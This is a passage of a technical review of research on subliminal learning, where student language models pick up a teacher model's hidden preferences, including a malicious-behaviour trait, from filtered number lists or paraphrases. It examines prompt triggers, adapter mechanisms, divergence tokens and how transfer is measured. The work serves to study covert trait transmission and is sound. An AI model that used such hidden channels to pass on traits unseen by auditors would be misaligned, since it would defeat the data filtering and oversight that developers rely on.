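| ChatGPT (rank 8) | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| Empty (rank 8) | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

With an empty prompt, the Qwen student names the wolf 12.9% of the time and the ChatGPT student about as often, and both stay between about 11 and 13% at every rank tested. Qwen probably names the wolf about that often with an empty prompt regardless of the training. If so, the 12.9% is not a remnant of the preference, although it exceeds 8.9%, and the swap removed practically the whole effect. The ChatGPT student's 0.9% is below the untrained rate, so its training made it name the wolf less often under the Qwen prompt.

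Matching prompts are not sufficient either. The next table gives the highest rate at any rank for students trained and tested with the same prompt. The gibberish prompt is three nonsensical sentences.

| Prompt in training and testing | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.0% | 71.9% | 21.4% | 50.4% |
| ChatGPT | 1.3% | 12.6% | 1.5% | 97.9% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 14.9% | 41.9% | 75.8% |
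| Gibberish | 3.7% | 46.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| "You are helpful." | 1.8% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Empty | 2.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% | 19.9% |

The wolf's 97.9% is an exception. With the ChatGPT prompt, the preferences for cats and owls didn't transfer at all, and the eagle's rate was no higher than a Qwen-trained student's under the same prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that prompts work better when they name an entity such as Qwen or Claude. But the gibberish prompt, which names no entity, worked well for eagles and about as well as the Qwen prompt for owls. Hu and colleagues' success with meaningless extra tokens suggests that a longer shared text may instead help by giving training more places to store the preference.

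Whether the text is present matters more than where it appears. Nief and colleagues trained owl students with the Qwen text in the system prompt, then tested them with the same text at the start of the user's message. At rank 128, the students named the owl in 57.9% of answers, compared with 13.5% when the text stayed in the system prompt.

Feng and colleagues asked all their questions under the default prompt, so their experiments don't show whether a student trained with a better learning rate or more data would keep its preference under a different prompt.

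### Where the adapter produces the preference

Nief and colleagues next switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens while the student processed the prompt and answered. Students kept most of their preference for cats or eagles when the adapter was on only at the "Qwen" tokens of the default prompt, but showed very little when it was on everywhere except those tokens. Nief and colleagues caution that changes at different positions may interfere with one another, so the second result doesn't rule out a usable signal at the other positions.

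They then narrowed the search to the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, and found that the adapter's changes to these layers in the first half of the network, at the "Qwen" tokens alone, were enough to recover the preference. Earlier research on how models recall facts found that early feed-forward layers add information about a named entity to its hidden state. Nief and colleagues suggest that training on the lists changes this step, so that when the student processes "Qwen", the altered layers add a signal that helps it imitate the teacher's digits. The animal question comes with the same system prompt, so the layers add the same signal there, which also favours the teacher's animal.

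With an empty system prompt, the shared tokens left for such a mechanism to use are mainly the markers that the chat template puts around each message. The wolf preference still transferred weakly in this case. Switching the adapter on only at these markers reproduced the preference, and switching it off there removed it. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested students without the template, the preference didn't transfer. Hu and colleagues' students with trainable embeddings fit this pattern, since their preference also had to pass through shared tokens.

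The adapter's change is fairly simple, since the leading term of each matrix's update carried most of the preference in Nief and colleagues' adapters below rank 64. Feng and colleagues, using 250,000 owl lists, similarly found that the leading term worked almost as well as the whole adapter up to rank 32, but at rank 64 it produced the owl in 59% of answers instead of 96%. The prompt experiments suggest that the leading term adds its direction strongly at "Qwen" or another familiar token and only weakly elsewhere.

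### A narrow trigger and a general signal

A student that prefers wolves only when its prompt says it is Qwen does not have a general preference for wolves. The teacher's preference also depends on a prompt, but that prompt is about the animal, whereas the student's preference depends on words that have nothing to do with wolves and just happened to accompany the numbers during training.

The signal itself is less bound to the training set-up. In their activation patching experiment, Nief and colleagues copied activations from a student with the Qwen prompt into an untrained model with the ChatGPT prompt. The untrained model still expressed the preference, even though a student usually loses it when its prompt changes in this way. The copied signal also worked at many tokens other than the model's name.

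The familiar prompt therefore seems to control whether the student produces the signal, but later layers can use the signal without that prompt. This fits either a learned direction for the animal that only certain text activates or a signal that only makes one word more likely, because later layers could carry either one from "Qwen" to the answer.

It's also unclear how unusual this dependence on the prompt is. A student trained on answers that openly praise wolves, always with the Qwen prompt, might also show a weaker preference for wolves under the ChatGPT prompt. If its preference weakened as much as it did in the number-trained students, the dependence would be a general consequence of fine-tuning with one fixed prompt, but if it kept its preference, the dependence would be specific to what students learn from numbers.

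## Whether number–word links carry the trait during training

Unlike the other explanations, the token view depends on the claim that a student starts to favour "owl" because it learns to write the numbers linked to that word. If so, removing those numbers from the training data should remove most of the preference. Zur and colleagues' evidence from prompts and from teachers' lists does not show whether it would.

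### Positions where teachers would choose differently

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace the transfer to divergence tokens. These are positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens after the same preceding text.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an owl teacher and a cat teacher have both just written a 4. The owl teacher gives 7 a probability of 46% and 2 a probability of 44%, and the cat teacher reverses these probabilities. Under greedy decoding, where a model always writes its most likely token, the owl teacher writes 7 and the cat teacher writes 2, so the token at this position is a divergence token. After the third digit, both teachers give the comma a probability of 99%. The student can learn almost nothing about the animal from the comma, because it is the same whichever animal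 the prompt names.

Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea by changing which tokens counted towards the training loss. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, students still acquired the preference when only the divergence tokens counted, and acquired less of it when those tokens were excluded. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* reports that removing the most strongly entangled tokens left the transfer intact. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning doesn't require global entanglement, meaning fixed links between tokens that hold throughout the data.

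The preference also survived greedy decoding. This is hard to explain under the original hypothesis, which relied on rare numbers becoming slightly more likely. If the owl prompt raises the probability of "087" from 0.1% to 0.14%, a greedy teacher still never writes it. But greedy decoding exaggerates near-ties. In the example above, the teachers differ by two percentage points, yet under greedy decoding one always writes 7 and the other never does. Near-ties may also explain why Zur and colleagues' 5% cut-off reduced the transfer without eliminating it, since both candidates in a near-tie usually pass such a cut-off.

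In greedy lists, the owl teacher's text differs from what another teacher would have written only at the divergence tokens, so every explanation predicts that leaving these tokens out of the loss will weaken transmission of the trait. The loss experiment is therefore limited evidence for the token view. Removing entangled tokens is a better test, because only the token view predicts that this will cause a large drop in transmission. However, many weaker number–word links remain after the removal, and their effects could add up.

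Divergence tokens also don't explain why the teachers diverge. When 7 is nearly tied with another token, an overlap between the rows for "owl" and 7 could tip the choice towards 7. A local version of the token view could therefore still be true, in which the higher score for "owl" favours different digits in different contexts and no particular number stands for owls.

Two further findings by Schrodi and colleagues make fixed links between numbers and words less likely. They located the transfer in the model's early layers, in line with Nief and colleagues' evidence from the first half of the network. They also found less transfer when they worded the student's requests differently from the teacher's, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Rewording a request leaves the numbers in the reply unchanged, so fixed links should have worked about as well as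 before.

### A few tokens hold most of the difference

Liu and colleagues measured how the signal spreads over a list. For a request p and a reply r, they define the preference gap as

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | comparison prompt, p)

where the average runs over several comparison prompts. For the owl, the comparison prompts named other animals. A positive gap means that the model finds the list more probable when its prompt is about owls. The log probability of a list is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gap also splits into one contribution per token.

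They scored 7,288 lists from an owl-prompted Qwen teacher and 7,404 from a teacher prompted for malicious behaviour. The five largest contributions in each list, measured by absolute size, made up on average about 67% of the total for the owl and 71% for malicious behaviour.

The lists run to roughly 40 tokens, so five tokens are about an eighth of a list. Some concentration would occur by chance: if the sizes of the tokens' contributions followed an exponential distribution, the largest five of 40 would hold about 37% of the total. The list format adds to the concentration, because separators are nearly certain under any prompt and contribute almost nothing. The measured figures still seem high enough to explain why training on a small share of the tokens can preserve the transfer.

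These percentages describe the gap, not the transferred preference. The total includes tokens that count against the owl prompt, and a token that contributes a lot to the gap may not have a large effect on the student. Liu and colleagues found that a list's gap correlated only weakly with the effect of training on that list for one step, at 0.09 for the owl in Qwen. But when they trained ten students on lists grouped by gap, a group's average gap correlated at 0.84 with the student's internal shift after 200 steps.

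In another experiment, they separated the preference from the prompt that produced the lists. They sorted lists from a teacher that loved cats by how much better an owl prompt predicted each list than prompts about cats, dogs, tigers and whales did. They then split the sorted lists into six equal groups and trained a separate Qwen student on each group.

| Lists from the cat teacher, by owl gap | Student names the owl |
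|---|---|
| Highest sixth | 15.7% |
| Second | 16.3% |
| Third | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 0.4% |
| Fifth | 0.1% |
| Lowest sixth | 0.1% |

The untrained model named the owl in 1.1% of answers. Students can evidently acquire a preference for owls from the right selection of a cat teacher's lists. Each row comes from a single student, and results for owl students vary widely between seeds, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the gap between the top two groups and the rest is large.

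The sorting used the whole model's predictions, which depend on the earlier layers as well as the overlapping output rows, so its results don't favour either the token view or the concept view. Sorting the same lists by how many owl-linked numbers they contain would test the two views more directly. If the students then showed no such divide, the linked numbers would have little to do with the preference.

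### When number frequencies are enough

The strongest support for a simple link between numbers and traits comes from small models without chat training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the experimenters fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and collected the first number from each of 10,000 completions. They then replaced every number in the untuned model's lists with a random draw from the collected numbers. The new lists matched the teacher's number frequencies, but no number depended on the request or on the numbers before it.

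Students trained on these artificial lists kept 40 to 92% of the usual transfer across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M. In four OLMo models with about a billion weights, students kept only 5 to 36% of a preference for elephants. In Cloud and colleagues' earlier shuffling experiment and related tests by Schrodi and colleagues, all on chat-trained models, most of the transfer also disappeared once the numbers lost their original order or context.

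The share of the preference that number frequencies can carry therefore seems to depend on the model. The bottleneck may partly explain this. Pythia-160M's hidden states have only 768 entries, compared with 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, so two rows pointing in random directions typically overlap about twice as much in Pythia-160M. But the Pythia models also differ from Qwen in their tokens, their training and how their teachers acquired the preference.

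Frequencies don't have to work through overlapping rows, since they could also be side effects of a steering vector. The artificial lists show that the order of the numbers is sometimes unnecessary, as the token view requires, but they don't show what happens inside the student.

### Four measurements of a link

Researchers have used "link" to mean several different things. The table lists Velmurugan's two correlations for Llama 3.1, his test with copied hidden states, and a measurement of how early the answer becomes readable.

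| Measurement | What it captures | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way behaviour | Whether numbers that become likelier under an animal prompt also make that animal likelier | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Row similarity | Whether overlap between output rows predicts how much a number prompt favours the animal | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Readability | How early the output rows can read the animal's final score from the hidden state | 0.259 | 0.269 |
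| Causal control | How early a copied hidden state determines the animal's final score | 0.254 | 0.540 |

The first two rows are average correlations. The other two are averages over the network's depth, so a higher figure means the effect appears earlier. For causal control, a value of 1 would mean that a state copied from another number prompt determines the answer from the start of the network.

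Row similarity predicted behaviour less well in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals, whereas it should have predicted about equally well in both models if overlapping rows produced the link. It also became less specific to the right animal. Velmurugan compared each number's overlap with the right animal to its overlap with the other 17, and the right animal's advantage fell from 0.155 to 0.046. In the 70-billion-parameter model, then, a number's overlap with "owl" would predict its effect on owls only slightly better than its overlap with "shark" or "panda".

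Causal control came earlier in the larger model for all 18 animals. Part of this shift could come from comparing relative depths, because the larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one has 32. But with eight layers left in each, the copied state had more control in the larger model (0.95) than in the smaller one (0.59). The changes in the other two measurements were too small to distinguish from chance.

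The figures for readability and control also show why reading a hidden state can mislead. In the larger model, a state copied halfway through the network could largely determine the answer, but the answer could not be read well using the output rows until much later. An animal's score can therefore depend on information that doesn't yet resemble the animal's output row, and a test that looks only for that resemblance would miss it.

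These results come from prompting. Velmurugan never trained a student, and a model that reads "23" in its prompt may use different mechanisms from one that learns to write "23". He compared his measurements with Blank and colleagues' training results for 16 animals. Row similarity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with transfer, just short of his significance threshold after he corrected for testing several measures. Causal control had almost no correlation with transfer, at 0.11. Blank and colleagues' measure of a steering vector's effect had a correlation of 0.77. Overlapping rows may therefore help predict which preferences students acquire, but steering vectors predict them better, at least in this small sample with one training run per animal.

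### Numbers made of several tokens

In models that split numbers into digits, as Qwen's do, the score of a whole number is the sum of the log probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it:

S(087) = log p(0) + log p(8 | 0) + log p(7 | 0, 8)

With this score, Velmurugan found no positive two-way link for three-digit numbers in his two Qwen3 models. Scoring only the first digit gave a correlation of about 0.02, also close to zero.

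Averaging over digits and pooling numbers of different lengths could still produce a positive link. Suppose three-digit numbers have higher average scores per digit than one-digit numbers because their later digits are easier to predict. Suppose also that a three-digit number in the prompt happens to make "owl" slightly more likely than a one-digit number does. Plotting all the numbers together would then give a rising line, even if, among the three-digit numbers, a number's score were unrelated to its effect on "owl".

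In the larger of the two Qwen3 models, summing the scores instead of averaging them changed the pooled correlation from 0.23 to −0.16, so averaging had created the link. This matters for Qwen2.5-7B, the model usually used in the number experiments, because anyone looking for linked numbers there has to choose how to score several tokens together.

### Do the numbers' scores rise with the animal's?

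One small experiment used the logit lens to look for the link at each layer. This method applies the final output rows to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens already score highly at each layer. The experiment's author describes it in a blog post as one night's work and calls the results inconclusive.

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and ten animals, each paired with the five numbers most strongly linked to it in Zur and colleagues' published data. The model had to name its favourite animal, with and without a prompt about loving that animal. The prompt's effect on the animal's own logit grew steadily through the layers, with an average slope of 0.18. Its effect on the linked numbers' logits stayed almost flat, with an average slope of 0.03. If the numbers' logits rose because the hidden state was moving towards the animal's row, both effects should have grown together.

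The post also points out that, in the published data, the size of the shift depended far more on the animal than on the number. The peacock prompt raised the logits of its most affected numbers by about 9 each, while for the octopus even the largest change was slightly negative. A shift that all numbers share would not affect which numbers appear in a list. And the five largest shifts out of many hundreds will stand out even when the differences are noise.

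This result deserves limited weight. The author assumed that links found in one Llama model would hold in another, and the flat lines may only mean that the links differ between the models. The logit lens can also miss information in earlier layers, as Velmurugan's results illustrate. The measurements come from a question about animals, whereas students learn from number lists. Zur and colleagues also found that an animal's linked numbers were overrepresented in that animal's lists, which is hard to reconcile with pure noise.

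### Editing the output rows

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* provides much better evidence that overlapping rows can carry a trait during training. The trait in its main experiments is a raised probability for a single token, such as "seven" or "owl". The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on random text, but the experimenters leave that token out of the loss. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for the token still rose from about 0.007% to about 50%.

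The experimenters then edited the token's output row in the trained student, removing the part that overlapped with the rows of its nearest neighbours. The probability fell below 0.1%. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. The edit hardly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, so it had not simply damaged the model.

The experimenters also left the neighbours out of the training loss. The token's probability after training was 49% with all of them included, 33% without the closest five, 21% without the closest twenty and 3% without the closest hundred. Leaving out equally common random tokens made no difference. In a further test without a teacher that had the trait, they trained a student to give more probability to a token's neighbours, and the token itself became about a thousand times more likely.

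These experiments leave little doubt that overlap can transmit a preference for a token. But a token's neighbours are mostly tokens with related meanings. For "seven" they include "eight", "nine" and "six", and for "owl", "eagle" and other spellings of "owl". None of these can appear in a filtered list of digits. Zur and colleagues propose a different kind of link, an accidental one between "owl" and "087".

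The paper's closest experiment to the usual setup uses teachers that have a favourite digit. Some students learned from the teacher's most likely tokens on number lists, and others from lists sampled from the teacher. The experimenters again left the favourite digit out of the loss. The digit's probability on neutral text still rose to 1.7% in both groups, about 110 times its starting level, and editing the digit's output row brought the probability back to zero. When the loss included the digit, its probability reached 7 to 23%. The paper therefore describes this route as causal but not dominant in number lists, and says that divergence tokens may carry most of the preference.

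Even here the trait is a number, and 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were other number tokens. Nobody has shown in this way that digits can carry a preference for an animal through overlapping rows. A version of the same edit could test this by taking a Qwen student that had learned to prefer owls from number lists and removing from the row for "owl" whatever it shares with the rows for the ten digits. The preference should collapse if the simplest form of the token view is right, and hardly change if the concept view is right.

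The transfer in the main experiments also works better between different models than transfer through number lists does. A Pythia teacher passed its token on to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a separately trained model with the same tokenizer, about as well as to a copy of itself. The paper attributes this to related words having similar output geometry in both models. Number lists work much less well between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 97% of students that were copies of their teacher's base model ended with a higher probability for the animal than any control student, with a median rise over controls of 35 points. When teacher and student were Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students passed the same test, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

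So the main thing number lists carry can't be the links between related words that separately trained models share. Accidental overlaps and steering vectors both remain possible.

The two mechanisms may also overlap. In the random-text experiments, a single direction in the hidden state accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose. The student had in effect learned one steering vector, and the output rows determined which tokens' scores it raised most. For a trait that consists only of a word's probability, the token and steering-vector accounts therefore describe the same change.

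### Full probabilities and sampled numbers

Several of these experiments used soft labels, whereas an ordinary student sees only the tokens that the teacher wrote. Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's. Training pushes the student's logit for v in proportion to

q(v) − p(v) with soft labels

1[v = t] − p(v) with a written token t

where 1[v = t] is again 1 for the token that the teacher wrote and 0 for all others.

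Suppose a teacher model with a preference for bears gives "bear" a probability of 0.1% at some point within an unrelated sentence, and the student gives it 0.001%. With soft labels, training at this position directly raises the student's score for "bear", even though the word never appears. Training on sampled text would raise the score by the same amount on average, because "bear" would appear about once in a thousand such positions. In the number experiments, though, the filter removes the word, so its score can rise only through training on other tokens.

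In the animal-name experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, removing the animals' names from the loss eliminated most of the preference for bears. The same pattern appeared with other animals and with preferences for trees and colours.

With soft labels, a few hundred different passages also produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Only the part of the preference that survived the removal could support entanglement. But the tokens that carried it may have included words related to bears, which the paper acknowledges it can't rule out. Like the row-editing experiments, this result supports links between related words more than links between words and numbers.

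Soft labels are not essential to entanglement, however. When the row-editing experiments used only the teacher's most likely token at each position, the trait's average probability was 51%, versus 55% with soft labels. The difference between the random-text experiments and the number lists must therefore come mainly from which tokens the student trains on.

### Preferences that pass through prose

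Links between numbers and words can transmit a preference only if the training data contains numbers. Gisler and colleagues had teachers transmit their preferences through paraphrases instead. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They kept only the paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness and that contained no words associated with the animal.

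They fine-tuned students on 10,000 of these paraphrases and compared them with control students trained on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the animal prompt. In a second version, the original sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the teacher's students named the animal than the control students did.

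| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the results in the second column, because students trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults named dolphins about as often as the untrained model did. A second model checked the paraphrases for softened insults and flagged few. On inspection, seven of these were softened or reversed sentences about dolphins, or 0.3% of those accepted. No human checked the full set of paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain.

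The dolphin result shows that a preference can pass between copies of a model without number-specific links. The token view could extend to prose if ordinary words also overlap with "dolphin". Gisler and colleagues looked for words that the dolphin teacher overused. One of the more suggestive was "wave", which occurred five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral ones. So few occurrences can hardly account for a rise of 19 points, but many smaller differences in the use of common words might. They didn't investigate the mechanism or test whether divergence tokens matter in prose.

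The owl results are harder to interpret. After training on number lists, Cloud and colleagues' students, also copies of GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl 48 points more often than the untrained model did. Students trained on prose named it 3.6 points more often than control students, and the reported p-value of 0.131 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +8. The two results should be closer if students learned the same direction for owls equally well from any text. Number-specific links could explain the gap, since they would transmit the preference only through number lists. The gap would also arise on the concept view if a direction for owls noticeably changes the model's choice of digits but hardly affects how it rewords a sentence about microscopes.

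## What a favourite-animal question can and cannot show

Most of the experiments so far measured the result by asking students for their favourite animal and using a program to search the replies for the word "owl". On the token reading, students say "owl" more often after training because training raises their score for that word. A student that had learned something like a love of owls would also say "owl" more often, so the concept reading predicts the same result.

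The original evidence for entanglement comes from almost the same test. In subliminal prompting, the model answers a question about its favourite animal, and Velmurugan records the animal's score after the words "My favorite animal is the". Feng and colleagues use the same words in one of their measures of what a trained student prefers. Both read the same score at the same position, although Velmurugan is testing for a link between a number and a word, and Feng and colleagues for a learned preference.

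### How far a rise should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a result favours one reading over the other:

odds after = odds before × P(result | concept reading) / P(result | token reading)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a higher preference rate has a probability of 0.9 if the concept reading is right and 0.8 if the token reading is right. Both are below 1 because transfer often fails for reasons unrelated to either reading. Someone who started with even odds would multiply them by 1.125 and end up 53% confident in the concept reading. The experiment would show that something transferred, but it would barely help them choose between the two readings.

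Suppose another test has a result with a probability of 0.7 on the concept reading and 0.1 on the token reading. For example, the student might name the owl more often as its favourite and less often as the animal it likes least. The odds for the concept reading would rise to 7 to 1, a probability of about 88%. Reaching those odds would take 17 independent results of the first kind.

People can dispute these probabilities, but the first pair should be close. Zur and colleagues proposed entanglement to explain why students say "owl", so that answer should also be likely under the token reading.

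On the same figures, a failure to transfer would move the odds more, to 2 to 1 in favour of the token reading. But a different learning rate can turn a failure into a success, so a single failure is poor evidence for either reading.

The favourite-animal question is more useful when the experimenters change something else, such as removing the owl-linked numbers from the training lists. The preference rate is a good measure in such an experiment because the two explanations predict different rates.

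### What string matching misses

The preference rate is an imperfect gauge. It is usually scored by checking whether the reply contains the animal's name, which Nief and colleagues warn can mislead. Their wolf students often gave "wolverine" as their favourite animal, and their dragonfly students often named bees. Both answers count as failures, although they suggest that the students learned something related to the teacher's preference.

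These near misses could be more informative than the hits. "Bee" seems to fit a learned concept better than a higher score for the single word "dragonfly", because the animals are similar but the words look nothing alike. However, related words tend to have similar output rows, so a push towards "dragonfly" might also raise the score of "bee". "Wolverine" is more ambiguous because it also resembles "wolf" in spelling. Knowing how often control students give the same answers would help, but Nief and colleagues report no counts.

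String matching can also accept wrong answers. Gisler and colleagues count a reply if the animal's name appears anywhere in it, even inside another word, so a search for "eagle" also finds "beagle". A search for "dragon" would find "dragonfly", which matters when a study tests both, as van der Weijden and colleagues' did. Matching whole words avoids these errors. In his prompting experiments, Velmurugan follows the original protocol and scores only the first token of the animal's name. For "sea turtle", that token could also begin "sea otter".

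The answer "Qwen" is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues found that many students that gave it still mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers. Such a student can score zero on the fixed questions despite having acquired the preference.

Van der Weijden and colleagues measured how common unusable replies were by having another model, Llama 3.1 8B, sort the replies into valid answers, refusals and everything else. They chose a judge from a different model family to make it less likely to favour answers like its own. Qwen's animal students gave only about half as many valid answers as its control students.

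A gap that large can reverse a result. Suppose a control student names the elephant in 6% of its replies, nearly all of them valid, and an elephant student names it in 4% of its replies, only half of them valid. The elephant student appears to like elephants less, but it names them in 8% of its valid replies, compared with about 6% for the control. Dividing by the valid replies doesn't fully correct the problem, because it assumes that the invalid replies would otherwise have named animals in the same proportions as the valid ones. If a student tends to say "Qwen" when it would otherwise have said "elephant", even the corrected rate is too low.

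Refusals cause the opposite error. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked about favourite politicians, the untrained Qwen model and the control students refused about 20 to 25% of the time, and students of politician-loving teachers refused less. If refusals fell from 25% to zero and nothing else changed, each politician would be named a third more often, such as 4% of the time instead of 3%. This could account for some small effects, but not the most extreme one, in which Donald Trump's rate rose from about 0.06% in control students to about 78%.

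### The same push from different starting rates

An animal's starting rate also affects how large its rise looks. If p is the probability of "owl" and z its logit, softmax gives

log [p / (1 − p)] = z − log Σ exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over every token except "owl". The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Adding 2 to the logit of "owl" and changing nothing else therefore adds exactly 2 to its log-odds, whatever the starting rate. The change in percentage points depends heavily on that rate. From the untrained Qwen model's 1.3% for owls, the same push would produce about 9%, a rise of 8 points. From its 9.5% for cats, it would produce about 44%, a rise of 34 points.

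In Nief and colleagues' results at rank 8, the cat had by far the largest rise in percentage points, but its log-odds rose by 1.8, the same as the eagle's and less than the owl's 2.2. The wolf's rose by 1.0. These figures are approximate because each rate is an average over fifty questions, not a single probability.

Van der Weijden and colleagues report their results as differences in log-odds between the animal student and the control student. They caution that this measure can become very large for a name that the control student almost never gives. Part of the problem is sampling, since a rate of 0.06% in 5,000 answers is three answers, and two more or fewer would change the log-odds considerably. High starting rates are also a problem because they leave less room for an increase. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 nano named the dolphin in 31.8% of Gisler and colleagues' answers. Qwen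 favours the panda so strongly under its default prompt that Nief and colleagues call its curve over LoRA rank strange.

Log-odds make animals easier to compare, but they don't help decide between token entanglement and a learned concept. The formula describes how a change in one logit affects the probability, and either one could change that logit.

### What drifts after any fine-tuning

Training on number lists can change a student's answers about animals regardless of which animal its teacher preferred. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the rank-128 students of the cat-preferring teacher named the cat much less often than the untrained model did. Training probably shifted their answers towards other animals or towards replies that named no animal, rather than teaching them to dislike cats.

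Drift can hide a real effect as well as imitate one. If the untrained model named the cat in 9.5% of answers and training on neutral lists reduced that to 1%, a cat student that still named it in 9.5% would have acquired a clear preference, but comparing it with the untrained model would show no change.

Comparing with control students trained on neutral numbers corrects for this kind of drift, but not for the loss of valid answers among van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen students. Their control students kept giving valid answers, so the loss must have come from something specific to the animal teachers' lists. A neutral control also doesn't show that the owl prompt transmits a preference for owls in particular, because any prompt about loving an animal might make students name owls more often. To test that, experimenters need students whose teachers were prompted to love other animals.

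### Every student against every animal

The results of such an experiment fit in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each kind of student and one column for each animal it might name. The made-up entries below show the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Student trained on | Names the owl | Names the cat | Names the wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl lists | +10 | −6 | +4 |
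| Cat lists | 0 | +20 | +3 |
| Wolf lists | 0 | −7 | +6 |

At most 2 or 3 points of the wolf student's 6-point rise seem specific to wolf lists, because students of the other two teachers also name the wolf more often, by 3 and 4 points. The cat's result is stronger than it looks, because other lists make students name the cat less often.

A simple statistical model separates these effects:

yᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + γ · 1[i = j] + noise

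Here yᵢⱼ is the change in how often student i names animal j, and μ is the overall average. The term rᵢ accounts for a student that names all the listed animals more or less often, and cⱼ accounts for an animal that every student names more or less often. The coefficient γ measures the extra rise when the animal matches the student's lists. In a complete table, γ equals the average on the diagonal minus the average elsewhere, which here is 12 − (−1) = 13 points.

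The rates in a row share a fixed total, which makes γ harder to interpret. A student that answers "owl" 80% of the time can give other answers only 20% of the time, so a strong owl preference lowers the other entries in its row and increases γ further. A row for students trained on neutral lists helps show how much of the difference comes from higher rates on the diagonal.

The table also requires no additional answers, because a program can search the same 5,000 replies for every animal's name. A study of ten animals therefore needs only ten kinds of student and a neutral control.

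A large positive γ is good evidence that owl lists transmit something about owls and cat lists something about cats, but it is weak evidence of what form the preference takes. The largest entries would lie on the diagonal whether each teacher's lists only raised the score of its animal's name or taught the student to love that animal.

### Multiple choice with other animals

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) turned the usual fifty questions into multiple-choice questions with five options, such as A for phoenix, B for cat, C for penguin, D for panda and E for lion. They told the model to answer only with a letter. They were studying cats, lions and pandas, and added the phoenix and the penguin as distractors to give the model more alternatives. They compared the probabilities of the letters, so they didn't need to sample answers.

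This removes several of the faults in string matching. "Wolverine" and "Qwen" are no longer possible answers, and the program doesn't have to decide what counts as a cat. But a model may favour some letters regardless of what they stand for. The five probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so one animal can gain just because another loses. Suppose the phoenix starts at 50%, the cat at 20% and the other three at 10% each. If training halves the phoenix's weight relative to the others, the cat's share rises to about 27%. Comparing the student with a control student given the same options in the same order reveals such shifts if they don't depend on the teacher's animal.

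Magistrali and colleagues used these questions to re-test students from Cloud and colleagues' number experiment. The students preferred their teacher's animal more than control students did, by 6.52 on the paper's scale for cats and 4.64 for pandas, but by only 1.40 for lions. The cat student gave its animal a higher probability than the control did on 96% of the questions, the panda student on 88% and the lion student on 60%. The shift for lions also did not stand out clearly from the shifts for other animals. Researchers can therefore use the method to distinguish fairly clear transfer from doubtful transfer.

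Multiple choice comes closest of the usual remedies to separating the two readings, because the student answers with a letter instead of the animal's name. If training raised only the output score of "cat", there would be no obvious reason for B, the letter beside "cat", to become more likely. A rise in the probability of B should therefore favour the concept reading somewhat. For example, if the chance of such a rise were 0.8 under the concept reading and 0.5 under the token reading (both numbers are made up), seeing it would move the probability of the concept reading from 50% to about 62%.

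The advantage is limited because the word "cat" still appears in the question. If training shifts the hidden state towards "cat" in general, later layers might use that shift to select the matching option and its letter. These questions also can't show whether training gave the student a preference for cats or only made cats more prominent to it, because every version asks for a favourite.

### Pairing questions and repeating the data

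Some wordings bring out certain animals more than others do. Suppose a control student names the dolphin in 60% of its answers to one question and 5% of its answers to another, while a dolphin student does so in 78% and 25%. The rates vary widely, but the differences, 18 and 20 points, are nearly the same. Gisler and colleagues therefore calculate the difference separately for each question j:

dⱼ = p_trait,j − p_neutral,j

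They ask each question 200 times, average the fifty differences and estimate the uncertainty from how much the differences vary. Comparing the students question by question removes the variation between questions that affects both equally, so this method detects smaller effects than comparing their overall averages would.

The resulting interval describes how the average might change with a different set of similar questions. It doesn't cover what would happen if the teacher wrote new training data. A simplified formula for the uncertainty in an average rise includes both:

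SE² = σ_L² / L + σ_Q² / Q

where L is the number of independently generated datasets, Q is the number of questions, and the two σ terms describe how much the rise varies between datasets and between questions. Suppose those variations are 8 and 15 points. With one dataset and fifty questions, the standard error is about 8.3 points. Doubling the number of questions reduces it only to 8.1, whereas generating six datasets reduces it to 3.9.

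Nief and colleagues' six sets of lists are more valuable than a longer questionnaire would have been, because new datasets guard against mistaking a peculiarity of one dataset for a general effect. They don't help determine whether the model prefers owls or only prefers saying "owl", since either preference could be equally repeatable.

### Do fifty wordings make fifty tests?

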